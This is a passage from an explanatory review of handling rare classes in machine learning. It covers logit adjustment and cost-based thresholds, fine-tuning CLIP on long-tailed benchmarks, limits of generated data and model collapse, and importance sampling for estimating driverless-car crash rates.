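The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the scores of rare classes most. The strength of the correction, τ, is 1 in the basic version, but developers may need another value because a network's probabilities are often inaccurate.

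Suppose a clinic's records contain 99 patients with a common condition for every one with a rare disease. A new patient has signs that are 20 times as likely with the rare disease as with the common condition. The odds of the rare disease are 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%, so an ordinary classifier chooses the common condition.

Subtracting the logarithm is the same as dividing each class's probability by its share of the data. This gives about 17 for the rare disease (0.17 / 0.01) and about 0.84 for the common condition (0.83 / 0.99), so the adjusted classifier chooses the rare disease. The division cancels out the class frequencies and leaves only the evidence, which favors the rare disease 20 to 1.

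Developers can apply the formula to a finished model or build it into training. To build it in, they add the logarithm of each class's share to its score before calculating the loss. This raises the scores of common classes relative to rare ones, so the model has to learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. Developers leave out the added term when they use the model.

Menon and colleagues showed that, if the model's probabilities are correct, the basic version minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. Researchers had been using the idea for simpler problems since at least 2000, but Menon and colleagues gave it a firmer justification for neural networks with many classes.

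### Balanced accuracy and expected harm

In the clinic example, the ordinary classifier chooses the rare disease when its probability is above 50%, and the adjusted one does so above 1%. Neither threshold takes any account of what a mistake costs. The standard rule, which Elkan (2001) set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. With two classes and no cost for a correct answer, that means choosing the rare class when its probability is above:

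cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The patient with a 17% chance of the rare disease is far above it.

The table compares the three thresholds using invented figures for 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the rare disease. A false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 50.

| Choose the rare disease above | Rare cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Harm |
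|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ordinary) | 30 | 10 | 99.2% | 65% | 3,510 |
| 2% (based on cost) | 80 | 990 | 89.9% | 85% | 1,990 |
| 1% (balanced) | 90 | 1,782 | 82.1% | 86% | 2,282 |

The ordinary classifier does the most harm, even though it has the best accuracy. The balanced one has the best balanced accuracy, but it raises so many false alarms that it does more harm than the one based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold would be about 0.1%, and the balanced classifier would instead miss too many patients.

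A test with equal numbers from each class measures expected harm only if the harm from missing a class is inversely proportional to the class's frequency in use. In the example, a miss would have to do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. There is no reason to expect harm to follow frequency this closely. On a benchmark with a thousand classes, mistaking one small brown snake for another counts as much as any other error, and confusing two diseases with the same treatment counts as much as missing one that needs urgent surgery.

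A cost-based threshold also depends on good probability estimates. If a model gives a group of patients a 2% chance of having the disease, about 2% of them should have it. Checking this takes many such patients, because even 500 would include only about ten with the disease. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that logit adjustment depends on accurate probabilities too. It also explains that developers can adjust a model to the mix of classes they expect in use, instead of a balanced one. But the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) points out that they usually don't know that mix.

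### Pretrained models still need balancing

A foundation model learns from broad data before developers adapt it to a particular task, so it may already recognize classes that are rare in the developers' data. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions, reaches 67.2% accuracy on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT without any training on that dataset. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the highest reported accuracy for a model trained from scratch is 41.0%, and two decoupled methods reach 26.1% and 29.3%. Pretraining therefore improved accuracy on these classes more than balancing methods did.

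Developers usually want to improve on that by fine-tuning CLIP, which means training it further on their own data. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of doing this on ImageNet-LT.

| How they adapted CLIP | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.0% | 67.2% |
| Light fine-tuning, ordinary loss | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, logit-adjusted loss | 81.3% | 51.9% |
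| Final classifier only, logit-adjusted loss | 77.9% | 67.7% |
| Light fine-tuning, logit-adjusted loss (LIFT+) | 81.0% | 73.4% |

Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss made CLIP much worse on rare classes. Replacing that loss with the logit-adjusted one raised rare-class accuracy by 30 points and lowered common-class accuracy by five, so pretraining hasn't made balancing unnecessary on this benchmark. The choice of method also mattered, since class weighting reached 63.5% while LDAM's margins reached only 35.0%, less than the ordinary loss.

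The five points lost on common classes could matter in practice, because if images in real use had the same mix as the training data, most would come from common classes. A model trained with the ordinary loss could then make fewer mistakes overall. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### Why heavy fine-tuning hurts rare classes

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter in CLIP's image network. Even with a logit-adjusted loss, it lowered CLIP's accuracy on rare classes by 15 points compared with before fine-tuning. To find out why, Shi and colleagues measured how close each image's features were to the average for its class. Full fine-tuning separated the classes well, but for rare classes, the training and test images no longer had the same spread around that average.

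When a class has only five photographs, training can pull them tightly together in many ways, some of which rely on features those five share by chance. The model may then place new photographs of the same thing too far from those five to recognise them. Logit adjustment doesn't correct for this, because it accounts for the number of images in each class but assumes that a class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), which introduced the original LIFT method, had already identified this assumption as the weak point.

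LIFT and its successor LIFT+ keep the pretrained network fixed and train a small add-on, which for ImageNet-LT has about 0.62 million parameters, compared with 86 million in the network. Training so few parameters distorts the model's features less. The add-on's size matters more than its design, since training a small, arbitrarily chosen fraction of the network's own parameters still gave 72.5% accuracy on rare classes.

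LIFT+ also starts its classifier from CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a speedboat", rather than from random numbers. When Shi and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, this step raised rare-class accuracy from 61.6% to 71.4%, but common-class accuracy by only 0.2 points. The name of a class can partly make up for missing photographs because CLIP has already learned from other pictures what the name refers to.

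*Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (Peng, Zhang and Cheung, 2025) adds a factor to the loss function to compensate for the mismatch between a rare class's few training images and the class as a whole. Shi and colleagues considered it infeasible to estimate that mismatch directly because rare classes have too little data.

### Rare in the benchmark, common on the web

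The gains on ImageNet-LT may not carry over to things that are rare everywhere. Most of the dataset's classes are ordinary objects or well-known animals, and a class can be rare there only because the training set includes few of the many available photographs. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the tench, a freshwater fish, as an example of a common class and the speedboat as an example of a rare one, although CLIP's training data probably includes many pictures of speedboats.

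The species in iNaturalist are a better test because many of them are obscure. Without further training, CLIP gets only about 4% of the rare ones right, and a larger version does little better at 4.9%. We would expect this from the log-linear trend if few captions name these species.

Pretraining also adds less here after fine-tuning. LIFT+ reaches 82.3% on the rare species, compared with 74.8% for the model trained from scratch that did best on all the species, which has the same network design. That gain of 7.5 points is much smaller than the 32 points on ImageNet-LT. With an ordinary loss, the fine-tuned CLIP model scores 71.2% on the rare species, below the model trained from scratch, so balancing improved accuracy on these species more than pretraining did.

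There is less room to improve on 74.8% than on 41.0%, which may explain part of the difference. The final 82.3% is also encouraging, since CLIP could identify almost none of the species beforehand. It had probably learned to detect shapes and patterns that distinguish living things in general. The dataset's hundreds of thousands of photographs of other species would have helped too, because a rare beetle looks much like other beetles. It's less clear what would help in the same way with a traffic break.

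### Imbalance inherited from pretraining

CLIP's pretraining data has a long tail, and the effects may persist after fine-tuning. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the imbalance in the fine-tuning data, which developers can measure, from the imbalance already built into the model's parameters.

They had no access to CLIP's pretraining data, so they estimated its class frequencies from CLIP's predictions. They searched for the frequencies that, when put into the logit-adjustment formula, made the predictions most accurate on a balanced set of labelled images. They then sorted the classes of Places-LT into nine groups, according to whether each was common, medium or rare in the fine-tuning data and, by this estimate, in the pretraining data.

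Logit adjustment largely removed the imbalance caused by the fine-tuning data, but not the imbalance inherited from pretraining. The model did worst on classes that were rare in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Adjusting for both imbalances during training didn't help either. On ImageNet-LT, it gave 72.0% accuracy on rare classes, compared with 73.3% when the researchers corrected the fine-tuned model only for the imbalance in the fine-tuning data.

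The estimated frequencies are a weak point in this study because they come from CLIP's behaviour. A class that CLIP seldom predicts will tend to count as rare in pretraining, whatever the reason, and would probably have low accuracy even if the training data contained plenty of examples. Counting concepts directly in public datasets, as Udandarao and colleagues did, would give a better test.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with too few examples of a class learns only some of the features that identify it. In one picture of a dog, one CLIP-type model relied mostly on the head and another on the body, so hiding the body would be more likely to mislead the second model. When they combined three models pretrained on different data, accuracy on the rare classes in ImageNet-LT rose to 75.0%, compared with 71.5% to 72.6% for the individual models. Accuracy on common classes also rose by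 about two points. Combining models often improves accuracy anyway, so probably only part of the gain comes from correcting the imbalance inherited from pretraining.

### Work from 2026

Researchers were still adding corrections for rare classes to CLIP in 2026. Wan and colleagues focus on backgrounds. If every training photograph of a speedboat shows the sea, a model can label them all correctly by recognising the sea. Wan and colleagues trained one model on unbalanced data and another on the balanced version of the same dataset, then mapped which parts of an image contributed most to each model's answer. The two models' maps were similar for common classes but much less similar for rare ones.

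Their method finds the common classes that an image from a rare class most resembles, and trains the model to focus on the same parts of the image as it would for those classes. The correction is stronger for classes with fewer images. Adding the method to LIFT raised accuracy on ImageNet-LT's rare classes from 72.8% to 75.2%, but lowered it on iNaturalist's rare species from 81.5% to 80.8%. Focusing on the right part of an image may not help much if the model still can't tell two similar species apart.

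In *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) leave CLIP's network fixed and train only a few extra inputs to it. They argue that class weighting and logit adjustment change a model's scores without reorganising its features, and they add penalties that push similar classes further apart. Their main measure combines accuracy on classes in the training data with accuracy on new ones, across 11 datasets. It rose from 70.4 to 73.6 when the largest class had four times as many images as the smallest, and from 70.0 to 72.5 when it had about 17 times as many.

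The method therefore helped slightly less with the more unbalanced data. Its benefit probably comes mostly from separating similar classes better rather than from correcting the imbalance. The starting score fell by only 0.4 points between the two settings, and even the largest classes had only 16 training images, so these datasets were too mildly unbalanced to show much about severe imbalance.

### What reweighting cannot supply

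Chen and colleagues also tested whether balancing improves a model's features or only its scores. They classified each test image by finding the labelled images with the most similar features, which bypasses the model's own classifier. On ImageNet-LT's rare classes, accuracy was 66.1% with an ordinary loss and 66.4% with logit adjustment. Balancing had barely changed the features, so nearly all its benefit came from using them better.

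That benefit can still be large. Changing the loss in Shi and colleagues' experiment produced a 30-point gain without new photographs. A clinic with a handful of Addison's patients in its records could benefit in the same way, because an ordinary classifier may detect the right signs and still predict the common condition.

All these methods need a list of classes, though, and most need a count of the examples in each. Developers can't give extra weight to a combination of road users that nobody has named. They also can't correct for the ways a few examples fail to represent a class. If all five photographs of a speedboat show it at sea, giving them more weight may only strengthen the model's reliance on the water. To recognise a speedboat on a trailer, the model needs a different photograph, or knowledge of speedboats from another source.

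## Can generated data stand in for rare examples?

Generated examples can improve performance on a rare class, but usually only if the generator adds information that the developers' own data lacks. In tests on real images, results range from a large gain on a rare skin lesion to losses on the rare parts of a land-use map. When successive models learn from the output of earlier ones, rare cases tend to disappear first. Keeping the real data in the training set can stop the average error from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will still handle rare cases.

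An image generator could supply the missing picture of a speedboat on a trailer, and generating images is much faster than staging photographs. When Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) photographed actors and manikins with fake injuries for *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, about four hours of work typically yielded only 8 to 16 usable images. Each generator they ran themselves made at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on one graphics processor.

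But a generator trained on only the five photographs of speedboats at sea has no more information than the classifier does. It can turn them into 5,000 pictures, but anything new in those pictures is a guess. It can put the boat on a trailer only if it has learned from other images what trailers and boats out of the water look like. Udandarao and colleagues found that generators also tend to do worse on rare concepts.

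### Bringing in outside information

Describing the rare case in words can add information. A specialist can write down how a disease looks on different patients, and a generator can turn each description into an image. This works only if the generator has learned what the words refer to. If its training data contained hardly any images of wormsnakes, a careful description may still produce an image of an ordinary brown snake.

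Editing a real image leaves less for the generator to create from scratch. Developers change only part of the image, for example by adding the signs of a rare disease to a healthy person's X-ray. They can also make variations on the few real images of the rare class. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) guides a generator with altered copies of real photographs instead of retraining it. Retraining may be infeasible when there are few real images.

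Developers can also make rare examples by combining common parts. They could paste cones from one road into a picture of another, or blend whole images. *Synthetic Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Long-tailed Food Image Classification* (2025) blends generated pictures of food with real ones, in datasets where some dishes have as few as one to four real photographs. But a picture of a new combination doesn't come with the right response to it. If a generator draws a patrol car weaving across a freeway, someone still has to label it as a signal to stay back.

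Finally, developers can filter the output, keeping only examples that pass an outside check by a person or program, or against physical laws. The check has to draw on information that the generator lacks. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns against filtering by similarity to a small local dataset, because the filter tends to reject valid examples of rare kinds along with the errors. A clinic that has never had a patient with Addison's disease might throw out every realistic generated example of the disease. Text filters can similarly remove authentic but rare language, according to *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026). Even a perfect filter can't add a kind of case that the generator never produces.

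### What tests on real images found

*Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo, 2026) adds generated images to ISIC2019, a large collection of skin-lesion images. It uses a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. It reports an improvement of more than 28% on the class with the fewest images. If that figure is relative, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 64%.

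Generated data that improves performance on rare classes can slightly reduce it on common ones. *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025) added "counterfactual" chest X-rays, which show how a scan might have looked if the patient's condition had been different. A classifier trained on the expanded dataset did better on rare conditions but slightly worse on common ones, such as an enlarged heart.

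Zhang, Hussing and colleagues got less encouraging results with a stricter comparison. They wanted to help rescue robots recognise injuries after a disaster, and had 362 images of 211 subjects. For each of five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding, they trained on images of 70% of the subjects and tested on real images of the rest. They used each generator to expand every class to 2,000 training images. The training set had about 250 real images in all, so at least seven-eighths of the images in each class were generated.

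They compared the generators with AugMix, which makes simple random changes to real photographs without a generator. The table shows the difference from AugMix in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, when they trained a complete image network for each task. The averages are unweighted means of the five published results.

| Method | Worst task | Best task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting from a real photograph** | | | |
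| IP-Adapter | −4.2 | +32.6 | +6.7 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | −0.9 | +9.3 | +4.2 |
| Img2Img | −9.7 | +21.8 | +3.8 |
| **Generating a whole image** | | | |
| StyleGAN2 | −20.5 | +8.6 | −2.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | −9.5 | +0.1 | −4.7 |
| OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5 | −26.9 | +4.7 | −13.7 |

No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks, and the researchers conclude that generation gave little or no benefit. But the three methods that started from real photographs did better than AugMix on average, while the four that generated whole images did worse. This fits the idea that a generator has less to produce from scratch when it edits a real photograph. The evidence is weak because each test set had only about 63 subjects and a few large gains account for much of the averages.

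The generated images also tended to be too easy to classify. The researchers picked about 50 of the best from each of several methods and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs. The classifiers' recall was 11% to 45% higher on these than on comparable real images. Many of the generated pictures had good lighting, a clear view of the wound and no dirt, so they added training examples that the classifiers could already recognise. All three methods tested at different ratios did worse with ten generated images for each real one than with equal numbers.

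To test whether the shortage of real images was to blame, the researchers repeated the experiment on photographs of welds. They expanded 500 real images of good welds and 500 of defective ones to 2,000 per class. AugMix reached 80.5%, while the generators reached 75.4% to 77.8%. The researchers didn't fully tune each generator, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They also cite earlier work in which generated images improved accuracy on ImageNet, where the generator had far more data to learn from.

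Generated data can also make models less accurate. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) labelled six kinds of land use in 408 overhead scenes. Residential land covers 56% of the area, roads 1.6% and rivers 0.6%. They trained a generator on one training set of roughly 270 scenes and used it to produce new labelled scenes. Adding these to the training data lowered the accuracy of all five mapping models tested, especially on the rare classes it was supposed to help.

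Each model used the same amount of computation in training with and without the generated scenes. This makes the comparison fair, since extra training alone might have produced a gain, but it means the generated scenes probably took training time away from real ones. Thin features may also be hard to generate accurately. Some of the models make predictions at a resolution where a typical road or river is only two or three pixels wide, so a small mistake in drawing one could make its label wrong.

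### How rare cases disappear

In all these tests, developers generated data once. Other problems arise when each new generator learns from the output of the last. Suppose a generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If a class has frequency *q*, the chance that a sample of *M* examples contains none of it is:

(1 − *q*)^*M* ≈ e^(−*qM*)

A random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of a class with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. A generator trained on a sample without the class will never produce it, so the class can't return. If the class survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round. Overall, the class has about a 73% chance of disappearing within five rounds of sampling and retraining, and an 84% chance within ten.

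Averaging over many runs of this process would hide the loss. The class's average frequency would stay at 1 in 1,000, because it would become more common in some runs as it vanished from others. After ten rounds, the runs that still had the class would contain about six examples of it per 1,000.

A larger sample makes a given class less likely to disappear, but rarer classes remain at risk. With 10,000 examples, the class above has only about a 0.005% chance of disappearing in the first round, but a class with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance. Unlike this idealised generator, a neural network can produce something that was absent from its training data, so a lost class may return, but nothing ensures that it will do so in the right form or at the right rate.

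Common sampling settings speed up the loss of rare examples. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and developers often make it favour the more likely words to avoid nonsense. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the model keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, and discards the rest. If one word has a 99% probability and another has 1%, the second can never appear.

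Lowering the temperature makes unlikely words rarer without removing them. The sampler raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.9, the 1% option falls to about 0.6%. Even if each new model had unlimited samples and learned the altered probabilities perfectly, five rounds at the same setting would reduce the option to about 0.04%, a 24-fold drop.

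### The dispute over model collapse

Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose the tails of the distribution, from a late stage, in which their output barely resembles the original data. They show that repeatedly resampling from a list of distinct outcomes must eventually leave only one.

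The researchers also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each successive copy on text generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models trained without any original data. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Part of the loss may have come from generating the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences. Later models also produced strange text that the first would never have produced, so some of their unusual output was new error and could not replace the rare cases in the original data.

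Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, asked how much generated data is worth. In their simplest model, a system answers correctly if it has seen that kind of case before. The frequencies follow the same kind of power law as in the earlier calculation of unseen cases, with exponent β. If a generator learned from *T*₀ real examples and a new model learns from *T* generated ones, the new model's error is roughly proportional to:

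*T*^(−*c*) + *T*₀^(−*c*), where *c* = 1 − 1/β

More generated data shrinks the first term but not the second. In that calculation, where β was 1.5, a million real cases left about 0.94% of future cases unseen. A model trained on a generator's imitation of those million cases can't get its error rate below that level, however many examples the generator makes.

Adding real data to the mix eventually restores progress. The error stays on a plateau until the mix contains about as many real examples as the generator learned from (*T*₀), and after that it depends on the number of real examples. If the generator learned from a million examples and 2% of the new data is real, progress resumes when the mix reaches about 50 million examples. Generated data can still help developers who have much less real data than the generator learned from, because it passes on some of what the generator learned.

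Experiments gave similar results. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where large divisors are rare. A second model, trained only on the first one's answers, failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on correct data had learned. When they repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own text, including 2% of real text greatly reduced the damage.

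The theory also suggests buying real data on the most common of the missing kinds, which restores normal progress. If developers buy data only on much rarer kinds, the plateau remains, and Dohmatob and colleagues call such purchases worthless. That judgment is too strong even for average error, because with an exponent of 1.5, fully covering every kind ranked at least twice as far down as the cut-off would remove about 70% of the missing share. The theory also counts all errors equally, so it would undervalue data on an extremely rare event that kills people.

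In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had mostly discarded the old data in each round. In practice, generated text is added to the real text already on the web. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories to compare the two approaches. Test error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept alongside the new. However, the original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this test provides little evidence about rare forms of human writing.

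They also proved a version of the result for linear models. If each round replaces the data, the added error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, *n*. If data accumulates, the round numbered *i* contributes only 1/*i*² as much as the first, so the total is proportional to:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds about 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds follow.

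By 2025, part of the disagreement was over definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including growing average error, shrinking variety and the loss of rare data. They consider a catastrophic rise in average error unlikely because they expect real data to keep accumulating alongside generated data. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but they don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the two papers aren't independent.

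Later theoretical results are reassuring only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Model non-collapse* (2025) finds that estimates of a list of frequencies can avoid collapse entirely if each batch keeps a lasting chance of including real samples. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data alone can't improve models from round to round, and that nobody has thoroughly evaluated filtering as a remedy. The practical advice is less controversial, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping real data in every round and avoiding very strict sampling settings.

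### Does a stable average protect rare cases?

A model can lose some features even when generated data is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment on photographs of faces, test error rose much more slowly when data was added than when it was replaced, and the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender. But the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories.

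Keeping the real data prevents one kind of loss, because a class that is missing from one training sample can still appear in the next. But the class may become a smaller share of the data. Suppose a million real examples include 100 of a rare class, and nine rounds each add a million generated examples with none. The rare class's share then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Developers can give those 100 examples more weight, but only if they know the class exists.

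How long collapse takes also depends on what we measure. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in the simple resampling model, the number of rounds before only one outcome remains grows with dataset size. For datasets as large as the web, they say, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Yet in the same model, a class expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

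Standard tests may miss the early losses. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), ordinary validation scores stayed stable at first, while the variety of the models' predictions was already shrinking. Counting examples of a rare class may miss such losses too. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small image generators for six rounds on a mix of fresh real pictures of clothing and the previous generator's output, some of which they had deliberately disturbed. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

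The disturbance had pushed images of other items across the boundary into the "bag" category and made real-looking bags less typical. The experiment used very small training sets and a class that was not especially rare, so the 57% is weak evidence about large models. Still, the experiment shows why developers need to compare generated examples with real ones as well as count them. For a rare class, that means setting aside some of the few real examples for testing, which leaves even fewer for training.

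## Can simulation replace experience of rare events?

Simulation can greatly reduce the driving developers need to measure how often a known danger causes a crash. But if the simulator gets the danger or its frequency wrong, its estimate may be precise but wrong. There is much less public evidence that practising rare emergencies in simulation makes driverless cars safer on real roads.

Unlike a generated picture of a danger, a simulator also computes what happens next, such as a collision if the car brakes too late. Developers use simulators both to estimate how often a system fails and to train it to fail less. To estimate the failure rate, they need to know how often each danger occurs in real traffic, whereas training mainly requires many dangerous situations with realistic consequences.

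### Importance sampling

The direct way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic *N* times and count the crashes. If each run has a small probability *p* of a crash, we expect *Np* crashes, and the count typically differs from that by about √(*Np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*Np*). Setting it equal to a target ε gives:

*N* ≈ 1 / (*p*ε²)

To estimate a one-in-a-million crash to within 10%, developers need about 100 million runs, which will contain about 100 crashes.

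Importance sampling makes dangerous runs more common and then corrects for it. Suppose a driver swerves in front of the car in one run in 10,000 in ordinary traffic, and developers make this happen in half of their runs. Swerves are then 5,000 times too common, so each run with a swerve should count as 1/5,000 of a run. In general, the weight of a run *x* is:

*w*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *p*₀(*x*) is the run's probability in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crash, divided by *N*. This estimate is correct on average if the altered traffic gives every possible crash some chance of happening, because a run that occurs with probability *q*(*x*) and has weight *p*₀(*x*)/*q*(*x*) contributes *p*₀(*x*), the same as in ordinary traffic.

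Now suppose that 10% of runs in the altered traffic crash, all with the same weight. That weight must be 0.000001/0.1, or 1/100,000. The relative error depends on the 10% rate:

√(0.9 / (0.1*N*)) = 3/√*N*

This reaches 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million. In principle, if developers simulated only crashes, a single run would give the exact answer. But they would already have to know the crash rate to calculate that run's weight, as *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) points out.

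### Why the weights become unstable

Equal weights are hard to achieve in a scene with many variables, such as the speed and position of every vehicle. If the variables are independent, a run's weight is the product of one ratio per variable, so small differences in the ratios can multiply into large differences in weight.

Suppose each variable has two equally likely values, and developers raise the probability of the riskier one to 60% in simulation. The ratio of real to simulated probability is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, when the riskier value comes up, and 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, when it doesn't. A run's weight is the product of these ratios across its variables. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight is about 1.04 for one variable and grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of equally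 weighted runs they are worth.

| Variables changed | Average squared weight | What a million runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 665,000 runs |
| 100 | 59 | 17,000 runs |
| 500 | 730 million | Less than one run |

With 500 variables, a typical run has a weight of about 0.00004. The average weight is still 1 because a few extremely unlikely runs have enormous weights. A sample usually contains none of these runs, so the estimate is usually too low, and nothing in the results indicates the error.

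Developers can avoid this by changing only the few variables that matter, since an unchanged variable contributes a ratio of exactly 1, but they have to know which ones matter. According to Liu and Feng, the exponential growth is why most such tests of driverless cars cover only short scenes with few other road users.

A search for dangerous traffic can also miss a whole type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with just two variables and three separate regions of failure. An existing method easily missed the third region, which biased its estimate of the failure rate. A real traffic scene has far more variables, and so far more places where a search could miss a failure.

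### From a simulated highway to a test track

O'Kelly and colleagues tried importance sampling on a complete driving system in 2018. They simulated six vehicles, including the car under test, on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. The scene had about 500 variables, of which 404 controlled how the other drivers behaved. They used government recordings of highway traffic to model ordinary driving.

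Their software ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, made the traffic more like those, and repeated the process. This traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it went 20% faster. The researchers limited how far the traffic could change to keep the weights stable and the drivers realistic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, far below the 100,000-fold increase in the ideal example.

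The search also takes computing time. In one test, 100,000 ordinary runs gave a standard error of 14 dangerous events per million runs, and 100,000 runs with importance sampling reduced it to about 9. But the search for the right traffic had already used 500,000 runs. By the formula above, spending all 600,000 on ordinary simulation would have reduced the error to about 4.5. In the main test, on a car that steered from camera images, the search took only 20,000 runs.

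Feng, Liu and colleagues reported a far larger saving in *Nature* in 2023, using dense reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, rewarding good results. The software controlled the vehicles around the car being tested and learned to make dangerous moves. The researchers removed the long stretches of driving when everyone behaves as expected and kept the critical moments, such as another driver running a red light. This approach follows from their curse-of-rarity theorem, in which ordinary data obscures the rare cases.

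They then put a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan, one built like a city and one like a highway. Mcity, the research partnership that Liu directs, reports in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that the method can reduce the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, or 10,000-fold, though the headline gives a factor of 1,000. The developers have also given a range of 1,000 to 100,000.

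Those figures measure how quickly the method reaches an estimate, not whether the estimate is right for real roads. If real drivers run red lights ten times as often as drivers in the model of ordinary traffic, the estimated number of crashes from that cause will be about ten times too low, however many simulations the developers run.

### Finding faults in commercial software

Most of this research used simple driving software that crashes fairly easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial system for driverless trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the truck misjudged that vehicle's position. A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs, while the commercial system didn't crash in any of 2,000. By the rule of three, this shows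 only that the commercial system's crash rate in this scene was below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then used two methods to search for position errors that would cause a crash. Adaptive stress testing rewards software for finding the most probable errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly picks the errors that bring the vehicles closest together and trains a generator to produce more like them. After 1,000 training runs each, the first method caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs and the second in 3.1%.

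Both methods deliberately look for errors that cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate. The method with the lower percentage was in some ways more useful, because its failures were more varied and came from much more probable errors. In four of the nine collisions it found, the truck could not have braked hard enough, so better decisions at that point would not have helped. The other five came from faults in the planning software that engineers could try to fix.

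Warner and colleagues assumed a limit on position error that grows with distance, but didn't measure how often real sensors make such errors. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. However, the simulated truck always detected the other vehicle, so this search could not have found crashes caused by failing to see it at all.

### Training in simulated danger

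A simulator can teach a car to avoid crashes without anyone labelling the right response, because the simulator calculates the result of each action the car tries. This works only for harms that developers have programmed the simulator to count. A simulated car that passes a traffic break or a stopped school bus may not hit anything, so it would learn that passing is fine unless someone had added a penalty.

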